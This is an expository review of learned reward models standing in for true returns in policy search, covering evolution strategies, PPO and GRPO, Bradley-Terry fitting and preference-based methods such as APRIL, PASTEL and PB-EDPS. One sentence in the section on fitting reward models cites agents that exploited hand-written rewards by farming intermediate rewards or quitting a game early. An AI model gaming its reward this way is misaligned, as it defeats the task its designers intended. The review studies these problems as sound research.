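# Learned reward models as substitutes for true returns in policy search

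## True returns, learned rewards and policy search

Policy search produces skilled behaviour by trial. A program tries many versions of a decision rule, or policy, scores what each one does, and moves toward the versions that score well. The score ought to be the true return, which is the total reward a policy earns under the reward function that defines the task. For many tasks nobody has written such a function, so the search uses a substitute. This is usually a reward model, a function that researchers fit to human judgements, most often choices between two examples of behaviour. A policy that the model scores highly may not earn a high true return, and an experiment can check whether it does only if someone knows the true return and keeps it from the search.

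### Policies, trajectories and returns

The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. They can be defined using CartPole, a small control task that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses as a textbook example. A cart with a pole hinged on top moves along a short track. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force.

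A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. A very simple one multiplies the four state numbers by four weights, adds up the results, and pushes right if the sum is positive. Those four weights are the policy's parameters, written θ. A trajectory, or rollout, is the record of states and actions from one run. The reward is a number attached to each step. In CartPole it is 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and the episode ends when either limit breaks. The return adds up the rewards along the trajectory:

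R(τ) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1, the return in CartPole is the number of steps before the pole falls. One episode can be lucky, so the quality of a policy is its expected return, J(π), estimated in practice by averaging the returns of several episodes.

Language models fit a simpler version of the same scheme. In Lambert's description, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The episode ends there, with one reward for the complete answer and no discounting.

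### Three ways to search

Sigaud and Stulp (2018), in *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains*, define policy search as the problem of improving a policy when the function from behaviour to score is a black box. One can run a policy and observe its score, but no formula gives the gradient. Policy search methods therefore have to vary something at random to find out which changes raise the score, and the main families of methods differ in what they vary.

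An evolution strategy varies the parameters. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, give a version short enough to state in full:

1. Draw n random noise vectors ε₁ … εₙ, each as long as θ.
2. For each one, run the policy with parameters θ + σεᵢ for a whole episode and record its return Fᵢ. The constant σ sets the size of the perturbations.
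3. Update θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ, where α is the learning rate.
4. Repeat.

Suppose a noise vector ε raises the CartPole weight on the pole's angle, and the resulting policy lasts 120 steps. Its mirror image, −ε, lowers the same weight, and that policy lasts 40 steps. Their contributions, 120ε and −40ε, sum to 80ε, so the update raises the weight. Salimans and colleagues sampled in mirrored pairs like this. The best-known related method is CMA-ES, which Hansen (2016) describes in detail in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones. It also stretches the distribution along directions that have produced good candidates and adjusts the overall step size.

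Both methods use only one number from each episode. Salimans and colleagues could therefore spread the work over 1,440 processors, which exchanged little besides single returns, and teach a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. Strictly, the search needs only the ranking of these numbers. Salimans and colleagues replaced returns with their ranks before each update to reduce the effect of outliers. CMA-ES uses only the ranking by design so, as Hansen points out, any transformation of the score that preserves order leaves its behaviour unchanged.

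A rank-based search takes exactly the same steps on a learned score as on the true return if both put the policies in the same order, even if the learned score has the wrong scale or compresses the top of its range. This order depends on each policy's overall score, and preserving the order of individual episode returns does not guarantee it. For example, if one policy earns 0 and 200 in two episodes and another earns 90 and 90, the first has the higher average. If the square root of each episode's return is taken before averaging, the second has the higher average, 9.5 to 7.1.

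A policy gradient varies the actions. The policy must now be random, so that in a given state it might push right with probability 0.7. The search runs some episodes, asks of each action whether it led to more reward than usual from that state, and shifts the probabilities accordingly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the usual estimate of the uphill direction as

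ĝ = average over steps of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ

where Âₜ is the advantage, the estimated surplus of that action over the policy's average from the same state. If a rightward push has a positive advantage, the update raises the 0.7.

Two algorithms of this type, PPO and GRPO, appear often in work on learned rewards. PPO, introduced by Schulman and colleagues, takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience and removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20 per cent, of its value before the update. A second network, the value function, predicts the return from each state, and this prediction is the baseline for the advantages. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network and instead samples a group of answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard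 deviation.

With four answers scoring 2, 1, 1 and 0, the GRPO advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Adding 10 to every score or doubling them all would leave the advantages unchanged, but compressing the top of the scale would change them, so GRPO is sensitive to more kinds of distortion in its scores than CMA-ES is. The scores may come from a reward model or from anything else that grades an answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the same algorithm with scores from a program that checks the answer and returns 1 or 0.

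A policy gradient can use a single total reward per episode, crediting every action with the same number, but it works poorly when episodes are long. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in the gradient estimate then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the corresponding term for evolution does not depend on episode length. Discounting and value functions reduce the noise at the risk of bias. When rewards arrive at every step, policy gradients tend to do better than evolution because they can use each reward, while evolution uses only the sum. On most Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that evolution needed three to ten times as much data to match A3C, an established policy gradient method.

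Language models bring one more ingredient. A model that has already learned to write should not drift far from that starting point while it chases a score, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty based on the KL divergence:

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)], averaging over answers y from the trained policy π

The divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become since training began. If the original model gave two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The *DeepSeekMath* run set β to 0.04. Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, but theirs measures the distance from the policy just before the current update, so it limits the size of each update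 but not the total distance from the original model.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt from a fixed policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing any parameters. The scores are used only at the end, to identify the top answer. In CartPole, the equivalent would be to simulate sixteen episodes from the same starting position and then replay the pushes from the best one. In rejection sampling, the reward model also selects among candidate answers, but the language model then trains on the selected ones.

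Although nothing has been trained, best-of-n still shifts the distribution of answers, and the shift has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the policy's possible answers that a given answer outscores. For a single draw u is uniform between 0 and 1; for the best of n draws its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

as long as no two answers tie. Sixteen samples come to about 1.8 and a thousand to about 5.9, so even very heavy sampling stays fairly close to the original policy. The formula also lets experimenters put best-of-n and gradient training on one axis and ask what each gains for the same distance moved.

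### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

CartPole avoids the main difficulty, which is specifying the reward, because its reward fits on one line. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives two cases where this is much harder, a robot helping around the house and a car in city traffic. Hand-written rewards for such goals tend to have loopholes. The survey cites agents that kept collecting intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

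People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify, but they cannot judge behaviour as fast as a search generates it. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 answers per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass over the pool would require some 9.2 million judgements. At a minute each, that is more than 75 years of full-time work. By comparison, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. A reward model trained on a limited number of judgements can score a practically unlimited number of rollouts, and it is hard to see how large searches toward goals that people cannot specify could proceed without something similar.

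The standard way to fit one starts from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as an exponential, p = eʳ, turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in score. A function that turns a difference in score or return into a probability of being preferred is called a link function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88.

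Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the judges' choices as probable as possible under the model. The loss for one comparison is the cross-entropy, which here reduces to −log of the probability the model gave to the item the judge picked. If the model scores A one point above B and the judge picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the judge picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the scores is larger. Over many comparisons of the same pair, the corrections cancel out when the model's probability equals the observed frequency. If judges choose A 73 per cent of the time, the fitted difference in scores is 1, and if they choose it 90 per cent of the time, the difference is 2.2.

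The size of a learned score difference reflects how often judges disagree, and only indirectly how much better one item is. If judges never disagree, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it and something other than the loss has to stop training. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train for only one pass through the data.

For trajectories, the score of a clip is the sum of the learned rewards on its steps:

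R̂(τ) = Σ γᵗ r̂(sₜ, aₜ)

The judge compares whole clips, and fitting r̂ to those comparisons assigns a reward to each step. If the judge keeps choosing CartPole clips with the pole near vertical, r̂ will rise for small angles, even though the judge never rated an angle. Christiano and colleagues brought this scheme to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general procedure as alternating between two phases. The first collects comparisons and refits the reward. The second runs the policy search on the refitted reward, producing new rollouts for the next comparisons.

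The comparisons cannot determine the learned reward's zero point, because adding the same constant to every step reward adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length and leaves every predicted preference unchanged. If the learned reward runs from 1 for an upright pole down to 0 for a falling one, the model fits the judgements equally well after 2 is subtracted from every step reward. But each further step now lowers the return, so the best CartPole policy drops the pole at once to end the episode. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the whole approach tacitly assumes the learned function has the same optimal policy as the true reward, which a good fit to comparisons does not guarantee.

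### Step rewards, return estimates and raw comparisons

A learned reward for each step is one of several substitutes for the true return in policy search, and the literature's labels do little to distinguish them. Kaufmann and colleagues find that "preference-based reinforcement learning" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback" are used in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways. It is safer to distinguish the substitutes by what the learned function takes as input.

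A step reward takes a state and an action as input, so it can score any stretch of behaviour from any policy. Every search method above can use it. Evolution sums it over an episode, while a policy gradient uses it at each step.

An estimate of the return takes a whole policy and predicts how well it will do. In CartPole, it would map the policy's four weights directly to an expected number of steps. Sigaud and Stulp treat such models separately from models over states and actions. Their main example is Bayesian optimisation, which uses the model's uncertainty to choose the next policy to try. An estimate of the return suits evolution, which needs only one number per policy, but it doesn't evaluate individual actions, such as a single push, so it cannot supply a policy gradient with advantages. It also scales poorly with the number of parameters. The models in Sigaud and Stulp's survey learn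 from measured returns and are used to reduce the number of trials. An estimate becomes a substitute for the true return only when its training data come from somewhere else, such as an expert's ranking of policies.

Policy search can use raw comparisons without fitting a reward model. A judge compares two rollouts, and the search acts on which one is judged better. This suits evolution, which needs only an ordering of candidates, and it avoids the reward model's errors. However, each new candidate needs a new comparison, whereas a fitted model could score it without another judgement.

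PPO's value function predicts the return under whatever reward the search is using. If that reward comes from a faulty model, the value function will predict the faulty score, perhaps very accurately. It is not another substitute for the true return, though it is easy to mistake for one because it is also a learned prediction of return.

### The performance gap

To find out what a substitute costs, run the same search twice, once on the true return and once on the substitute, and score both resulting policies on the true return:

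performance gap = J(policy from the true return) − J(policy from the substitute)

If CartPole policies evolved on the real step count last 200 steps on average, and policies evolved on a learned reward last 170, the gap is 30 steps. This calculation doesn't use the learned reward's scores for the second group, which may well be high because the search was maximising them.

Computing J requires a task with a known reward function, so much of the evidence comes from games, simulators and other settings where no substitute was needed. The learner must not see that function, or the experiment tests nothing. It often gets information about the function only indirectly, from a program that uses the true reward to answer comparison queries in place of a person. These synthetic labels are cheap and free of human error, so any remaining gap must come from the fitting or the search. They probably also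 make the method look better than it would with human judges, who get tired and disagree. For language models, no formula gives the quality of an answer, so researchers sometimes use a fixed scoring model as the "gold" reward and hide it from the search.

The gap can be negative because its baseline is the result of a search on the true return, and that search can get stuck. For example, a learned reward that rises smoothly as the pole nears vertical may be easier to optimize than a true reward that stays at 1 until the pole falls. The gap could never be negative if it were measured against the best possible policy, but nobody knows what that policy is except in very small problems.

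The gap also depends on how the policy was trained. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) object that judging a reward model by the policy it produces confuses the quality of the model with the quality of the training, since an unstable run can make a good model look poor. Their alternative needs neither a training run nor the true reward. It builds a sequence of steadily improving policies from the preferred trajectories and checks whether the reward model ranks them in the same order. The method assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an expert who is already optimal under the unknown reward, which is a strong assumption for ordinary comparison data. Where the true return is available, it is simpler to repeat both searches with several random seeds and equal budgets. The resulting gap still reflects the reward model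 and the search method together, so a different search on the same model may well produce a different gap.

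## Searching on a return estimate learned from expert rankings

An evolution strategy can search for policies using a return estimate learned from an expert's rankings of whole policies. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) develops such a method for swarm robotics, where many small robots work together. The designer of a swarm knows what the group should do but usually not what each robot must do to achieve it, so she can neither write a reward for one robot nor demonstrate the right behaviour. She can still watch two behaviours and say which comes closer to the goal. Akrour and colleagues aimed to learn a competent policy from a few dozen to a couple of hundred such judgements.

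Their method repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs a policy in front of the expert.
2. The expert ranks it against the policies she has already seen.
3. A ranking algorithm refits the return estimate to all the rankings so far.
4. The robot searches for a new policy that does well on the estimate, and demonstrates it next.

### Scoring a policy from its sensor log

Each policy is a small neural network with 121 parameters that turns the readings of eight infrared sensors into two motor commands. When Akrour and colleagues used those parameters as the input to the return estimate, the estimate learned very little. Networks with similar weights may behave quite differently, since a slight change to one weight can make the robot turn left at an obstacle where it used to turn right, which changes everything it does afterward.

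They used a description of behaviour instead. During a run, the robot logs its sensor and motor values at every time step. A clustering rule adds a log entry to a list of sensorimotor states if it is further than a set distance from every state already listed. The list had fewer than 1,000 states in these experiments, and a policy's description is the fraction of time it spends in each. A robot that spends 70 per cent of a run in the open, 20 per cent beside a wall and 10 per cent in a corner would have the description μ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

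This description does not include the robot's distance from the target or from another robot. Those distances would probably make the estimate much easier to learn, but the robot cannot measure them itself. Obtaining them would require a simulator, and swarms are hard to simulate because the computation needed grows faster than the number of robots and real robots differ from one another. Without these distances, places that produce the same sensor readings count as the same state. The infrared sensors reach only 6 cm, so all locations far from a wall look alike.

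The estimate is a weighted sum of these fractions, J(μ) = w · μ. A ranking support vector machine chooses the weights by solving

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ, subject to w·μᵢ − w·μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair in which the expert preferred i to j

The preferred policy should score at least one point higher than the other. The slack ξᵢⱼ is any shortfall from this margin, C sets the penalty for shortfalls, and the first term keeps the weights small. A pair in which the preferred policy leads by more than a point does not affect the fit. Unlike in the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a score difference here does not reflect how often judges disagree.

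A linear estimate of this kind is also a table of step rewards, since each step in state i adds wᵢ, divided by the length of the run, to the total. Those steps come from a logged run, so the robot has to execute a policy before scoring it.

### The search and what it saved

Akrour and colleagues searched on the estimate with a (1+7) evolution strategy, which keeps one parent network and adds Gaussian noise to its weights to make seven variants. It runs all seven and replaces the parent if the best variant outscores it. The variance of the noise starts at 0.3, grows by a factor of 1.5 after an improvement, and shrinks by about a tenth otherwise. Between demonstrations, the strategy ran for ten rounds in a maze task and five in a task with two robots.

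The search could not use the estimate alone, because the estimate gives zero weight to states that no demonstrated policy has visited and so does not reward exploration. The search therefore maximises J + αE, where J is the estimate and E measures how far the candidate's set of visited states differs from that of the most similar policy in the archive. α rises after a demonstration that beats its predecessor and falls after one that does not. With J alone, only the order of the candidates would matter, as it does for CMA-ES, but adding αE makes the scale of J matter too.

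The method was meant for robots without simulators, but all the reported experiments were run in simulation, with a program acting as the expert. In the maze, the program preferred the run that reached the goal earlier or came closer to it. The most informative baseline, Expert-Only, dropped the estimate and chose among candidates using the expert's preferences. Because those preferences followed the true return, Expert-Only was in effect a search on the true return that needed the expert's judgements to score candidates. Averaged over 41 runs, the search on the estimate reached the goal after 39 demonstrations and Expert-Only after 140. In the other task, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the estimate cut the number of demonstrations by a factor of about ten.

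These savings are in human judgements, not robot time. With ten rounds of seven candidates between demonstrations, the robot would have executed more than 2,500 runs by the 39th demonstration, while Expert-Only needed about 140. Expert-Only could therefore come out ahead when the robot is physical and the expert is patient. The experiment also doesn't settle what caused the performance gap, because the two searches had equal numbers of judgements but very different numbers of runs.

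The estimate did not help on the smallest task, a 4 × 4 grid world. A search that looked only for novel behaviour and ignored the expert found an optimal policy at about the 20th demonstration, ten earlier than the search on the estimate. Novelty search did worse than Expert-Only in the maze and with the two robots, where far more behaviours are novel but perform poorly.

### APRIL and the choice of demonstrations

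The novelty bonus is a crude way to choose which demonstrations the expert sees. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced it with a criterion that estimates how useful a ranking will be. The expert now compares each new demonstration only with the best one so far, so each ranking yields one bit of information.

After a few rankings, many weight vectors w are still consistent with everything the expert has answered. APRIL scores a candidate run u against the current best run u* by its expected utility of selection:

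EUS(u) = average over all consistent w of max(w·u, w·u*)

The expected utility of selection uses a maximum because the expert will keep whichever run she prefers. Suppose only two weight vectors remain, equally plausible, and u* is worth 5 under both. A safe candidate worth 6 under both has an expected utility of selection of 6. A risky candidate worth 9 under one and 1 under the other averages 5, but its expected utility of selection is (9 + 5)/2 = 7. APRIL would demonstrate the risky candidate, and her answer would also show which weight vector is right.

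With hundreds of sensorimotor states, nobody can compute this average exactly. APRIL approximates it by fitting the ranking machine twice, once as if the expert had preferred the candidate and once as if she had preferred the current best. Each fit represents all the weight vectors that agree with that answer. The criterion weights each case by the inverse of its minimised objective, because an answer that is hard to reconcile with earlier rankings is presumably less likely. In a test on artificial data with 10 to 100 dimensions, the approximation came close to a direct estimate from 10,000 sampled weight vectors, though it got worse as the dimension rose.

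Akrour and colleagues then tried APRIL on two standard control problems, averaging results over 101 runs of each. In mountain car, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, and the policy was a network with 37 parameters. In a simulated cancer treatment, a network with 397 parameters set a drug dose each month for a year, trading tumour size against toxicity. Programs played the expert, judging by the same outcomes used to measure success. For mountain car, these were the time taken to reach the top, or the closest approach to it. For the cancer treatment, the outcome was the sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months.

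In both problems, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's own demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy after 7 iterations on mountain car and 2 on the cancer problem, but it started from a complete expert trajectory. That trajectory contains far more information than a ranking, which provides only one bit, so APRIL's result is good.

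The other baseline, CMA-ES, never matched APRIL's performance, but this comparison is not very informative. By default, CMA-ES draws 4 + 3 ln n candidates per generation, rounded down, where n is the number of parameters, which gives 14 for the mountain car network and 21 for the cancer network. When APRIL had finished its 15 rankings, CMA-ES had completed about one generation on the first problem and none on the second.

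### How far a couple of dozen rankings go

Akrour and colleagues concluded that a couple of dozen rankings are enough to learn a competent policy. Twenty-four pairwise rankings carry at most 24 bits, which is too little to determine hundreds of weights with any precision. The claim can hold only if many different weightings lead to a good policy and nearly all the rankings are correct.

The simulated experts in APRIL made no mistakes. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists ignoring the expert's randomness among the field's common simplifications. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag acted as the experts themselves, ranking a small wheeled robot's attempts to drive up to another robot. They reported that the assumption of noiseless preferences "hardly holds". In one run, a mistaken ranking gave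 the state "nothing in sight" the highest weight, and the next policy went astray.

A new version of the algorithm, which allowed for errors, recovered one ranking later, and all five runs reached the target after about five rankings. But the task was easy, and the researchers had defined its 16 states by hand from the camera image, so the features were no longer uninformed. The same algorithm did much worse in a simulated grid world of 25 cells, where the expert was again a program. Only 75 per cent of runs there had learned to reach the target after 60 rankings. Akrour and colleagues blamed their approximation of the posterior over weights, which suggests that the number of rankings needed depends on the quality of that computation as well as the expert's answers.

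Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, varied the expert's reliability directly. Their simulated users made more errors when two demonstrations were close in value, and the true utility of the learned policy depended mainly on how error-prone the user was. Mistakes were concentrated at the start, when all the demonstrations are poor and similar in value. Long demonstrations, which APRIL relies on, also make ranking errors more likely.

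One experiment in that paper went well beyond two state variables. The task was to ride a simulated bicycle using a network with 210 weights, and the search needed only 15 rankings on average. CMA-ES searched on the learned utility this time, and with a simulator it could test as many candidates as it needed between rankings. Least-squares policy iteration, a standard method that derives a policy from estimated values of states and actions, failed to produce a decent controller from the same kind of learned utility. Whether a learned score is good enough can therefore depend on the search method.

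Later work on harder tasks needed many more comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) fitted neural networks as per-step reward models and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the APRIL line of work. Its judges compared clips of one or two seconds instead of whole runs, so the human time grew less than tenfold. In his talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) estimated that current deep methods need 500 or more judgements, orders of magnitude more than the older methods that choose their queries actively. He added that most benchmarks still use simulated users and that little is known about how well these match real ones.

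A couple of dozen rankings is therefore believable for a small control problem with a consistent judge and a roughly linear utility, but it is weak evidence about how much human effort larger tasks require.

### Evolving decision trees to fit a user

In the work so far, the expert cares only about what the robot does, but a user may also care about what kind of policy it follows, for example whether she can read it. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) alternates preference learning with evolution over decision trees, which reach an action through a series of simple tests on the state. Properties such as tree size belong to the whole policy, so rewards for individual steps cannot express them.

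Their algorithm, PASTEL, describes each tree by four attributes: the reward it earns, its depth, its number of leaves, and one yes-or-no property. This property is whether the tree tests a particular state variable in CartPole, and whether it ever takes a particular action in PotholeWorld, a simple driving task in which the agent changes lanes to avoid holes. The user's utility is a weighted sum of the attributes, f · θ, and PASTEL learns the weights θ from comparisons between pairs of trees.

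Unusually, PASTEL can measure the true return. It trains an ordinary reinforcement learning policy on the true reward, obtains its first trees by imitating that policy, and estimates the reward of each new tree from trial runs. It has to learn how much the user cares about reward compared with the other three attributes, because the standard in these experiments is the user's utility, which is hidden and includes the task's reward as only one part.

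Before choosing a pair to show, PASTEL removes every dominated tree, meaning one that another tree matches or beats on all four attributes and beats on at least one. Suppose tree A earns 500 with depth 3, tree B earns 450 with depth 5, and tree C earns 400 with depth 1, and they are otherwise equal. Any user who likes high reward and shallow trees prefers A to B, so her choice between them would give no information about her weights. Her choice between A and C shows whether she would give up 100 in reward for a tree two levels shallower. The filter requires knowing in advance which direction is better on each attribute.

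After each answer, PASTEL updates three separate estimates of θ by logistic regression and runs an evolutionary algorithm once with each. A tree's fitness is its estimated utility. The algorithm creates new trees by swapping branches between two parents and by mutations that change a test, rebuild a branch or cut one off. These trees join the pool for the next question.

Milani and colleagues tested simulated users rather than people. They created 35, one for every way of dividing a total weight of 1 among the four attributes in steps of 0.25, and ran each with three random seeds. They scored the recommended tree by its true utility, on a scale where 1 is what the same evolutionary algorithm achieves when it knows the true weights. The average score was 0.987 after 20 questions in CartPole and 0.977 after 40 in PotholeWorld, so learning the weights from comparisons lowered the score by roughly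 1 to 2 per cent of the available range.

PASTEL also beat both baselines in both environments. One, VIPER, ignores preferences and picks the tree with the highest reward. The other keeps a current favourite and compares it with random alternatives, without fitting a model of the user. These baselines are fairly weak, and the simulated users suit PASTEL exactly because their utility is linear in the four attributes it measures.

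Milani and colleagues also report that PASTEL is robust to noise, based on tests that set a parameter β to 10, 30 and 50 for "easy", "medium" and "hard" conditions. Under their formula, a higher β makes the user's answers more reliable. If two trees differ by 0.1 in utility, the user picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 10 and 99 per cent of the time at β = 50. The labels therefore seem to be reversed, which would mean that the main results, obtained at β = 10, come from the noisiest condition.

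Removing parts of the algorithm one at a time gave these scores:

| Version | CartPole | PotholeWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Pairs chosen at random | 0.988 | 0.971 |
| No filter for dominated trees | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| No evolution, starting trees only | 0.887 | 0.935 |
| All questions first, then evolution | 0.986 | 0.716 |

The filter helps a little, and choosing the pairs cleverly hardly matters, which is surprising given APRIL's emphasis on query selection. The last two PotholeWorld results come from versions that ask the user only about the starting trees. Recommending the best of those trees scores 0.935, but evolving new trees on the learned weights lowers the score to 0.716. Milani and colleagues explain that the starting trees cover the good policies poorly, so the user is asked about inferior trees and the learned weights are worse. Weights that are accurate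 enough to rank the starting trees can still be wrong about trees with very different attributes, and evolution will find the trees that those weights overrate. Full PASTEL shows the user new trees during the search, so she can correct the error.

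## Evolution with comparisons only: simulated cancer treatment

An evolutionary search can also compare candidates directly in every generation, without estimating their returns. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) tested this on simulated chemotherapy by running the same evolutionary search with two ways of ranking candidates. Evolutionary direct policy search (EDPS) ranks them by the average numerical return of their rollouts. The preference-based version, PB-EDPS, ranks them by comparing rollouts in pairs, without using their numerical returns.

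### How many rollouts to compare

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009) introduced EDPS in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*. It combines CMA-ES with a rule for how many rollouts each candidate gets. In every generation, CMA-ES draws λ candidates and takes a weighted average of the best μ. With seven candidates, three parents and a common choice of weights, the best candidate gets a weight of 0.59, the second 0.29 and the third 0.12, regardless of their returns. The updates to the step size and to the shape of the distribution depend on the same three candidates, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues could replace the ranking procedure without changing the rest of the search.

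Ranking is difficult because rollouts vary. Two patients on the same treatment policy may fare very differently, so a few rollouts per candidate give an unreliable order, while a large fixed number makes the search slow. A racing algorithm sets the number as it goes. In EDPS, a race works like this:

1. Run every undecided candidate once more and update its average return.
2. Compute a confidence interval around each average with Hoeffding's inequality. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of rollouts.
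3. Select a candidate once its lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of at least λ − μ others. Discard it once its upper bound falls below the lower bounds of at least μ others.
4. Stop when μ candidates have won a place or the rollouts reach a limit.

With seven candidates and three places, a candidate has to be clearly better than four others to be selected, and clearly worse than three to be eliminated. In the cancer experiment, the limit started at 3 rollouts per candidate. It grew by a quarter after each undecided race, up to a maximum of 100, and shrank by a fifth after each decided one.

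The race in PB-EDPS estimates, for each pair of candidates, the probability that a rollout of one is preferred to a rollout of the other. With n rollouts of each there are n² pairs to compare, and the estimate is the share that the first candidate wins:

ŝ = (1/n²) · (number of pairs in which the first candidate's rollout is preferred)

A pair that the preference rule cannot order counts as half a win for each side. The interval around ŝ extends by

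c = √( ln(2K²n_max/δ) / 2n )

in both directions, where K is the number of candidates, n_max is the limit on rollouts and δ is the accepted probability of a wrong selection. One candidate beats another with confidence when the whole interval lies above one half.

These intervals are wide. In the cancer experiment, with K = 7, n_max = 100 and δ = 0.2, c is still 0.23 after 100 rollouts of each candidate, so the race can separate two policies only if one wins nearly three-quarters of the comparisons. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tightened the intervals somewhat as candidates left the race, but many close pairs must have stayed undecided.

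Even so, in tests on artificial data, the preference race needed fewer samples than the value-based one to find the best five of ten random variables, and it was at least as accurate in most cases. Busa-Fekete and colleagues attribute this to the statistical efficiency of the win-rate estimate. Another likely reason is that a Hoeffding interval for the mean widens with the range of possible values, which they set to 8 in one of the two tests, whereas a win rate always lies between 0 and 1.

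Accurate races also use up the budget. Each cancer search had 10,000 training episodes, enough for only about 26 generations if every race had run to its limit. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suspected that such accuracy was unnecessary, since later generations can correct a poor selection, but they left the question open. *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (Wang and Lu, 2026) gives evidence for this suspicion. Running every candidate k times divides the number of generations by k. Extra runs quickly separate candidates that are far apart, but those near the cut-off are usually almost equal and can take a great many runs to separate.

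Wang and Lu run most candidates once and estimate each candidate's probability of holding each rank. They then give each candidate its average weight across those possible ranks. If the top three share the weight equally, a candidate with a 50% chance of being among them gets half a full share. This improved results under tight budgets when the rankings were unreliable, including in policy search. When the rankings were reliable, it could weaken selection, so they added a test that switches back to ordinary CMA-ES. Their method resamples the noise in numerical scores, so it would fit EDPS more easily than PB-EDPS.

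### Winning more often while earning less

More rollouts may not make EDPS and PB-EDPS agree, because EDPS compares policies by mean return and PB-EDPS by how often one beats the other. Suppose policy A always earns 5, while policy B earns 6 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B wins 60 per cent of comparisons but has a mean return of only 3.6, so with enough rollouts EDPS would keep A and PB-EDPS would keep B.

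They disagree because a comparison records only which rollout was better, not by how much. If B's good outcome scored 60 instead of 6, its mean would rise to 36, but it would still win 60 per cent of comparisons. A judge who compares single rollouts cannot report how bad a zero is or how good a six is.

The two orders match in some cases. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that if returns follow normal distributions, the policy with the higher mean also wins more than half the time. The orders also match when every rollout either succeeds or fails. If one policy succeeds with probability p and another with probability q, the first wins outright with probability p(1 − q) and loses with probability q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, so the policy that succeeds more often also wins more often.

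Win rates can also form a cycle. If a third policy, C, earns 7 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise, it beats B in 64 per cent of comparisons, B beats A in 60 per cent, and A beats C in 60 per cent. No policy beats both of the others, so a search that needs a ranking has to get one some other way.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues use the Copeland score, the number of other candidates a policy beats. A, B and C each score 1. If a policy D that always earns 0.5 joins them, it loses to all three, so A, B and C each score 2 and D scores 0. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, call {A, B, C} the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that, given enough rollouts, with probability at least 1 − δ the race keeps the whole Smith set if there are enough places, and otherwise fills every place from it.

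A drawback of the Copeland score is that, unlike mean return, it depends on which other candidates are present. In a pool of only A and B, B ranks first. If two policies identical to C join the pool, A beats both and ranks first with two wins, while B still has one. A policy's rank can therefore change between generations even if its behaviour does not, so PB-EDPS does not optimize a fixed function. The guarantee covers only a single generation, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues left the convergence of the whole search to future work.

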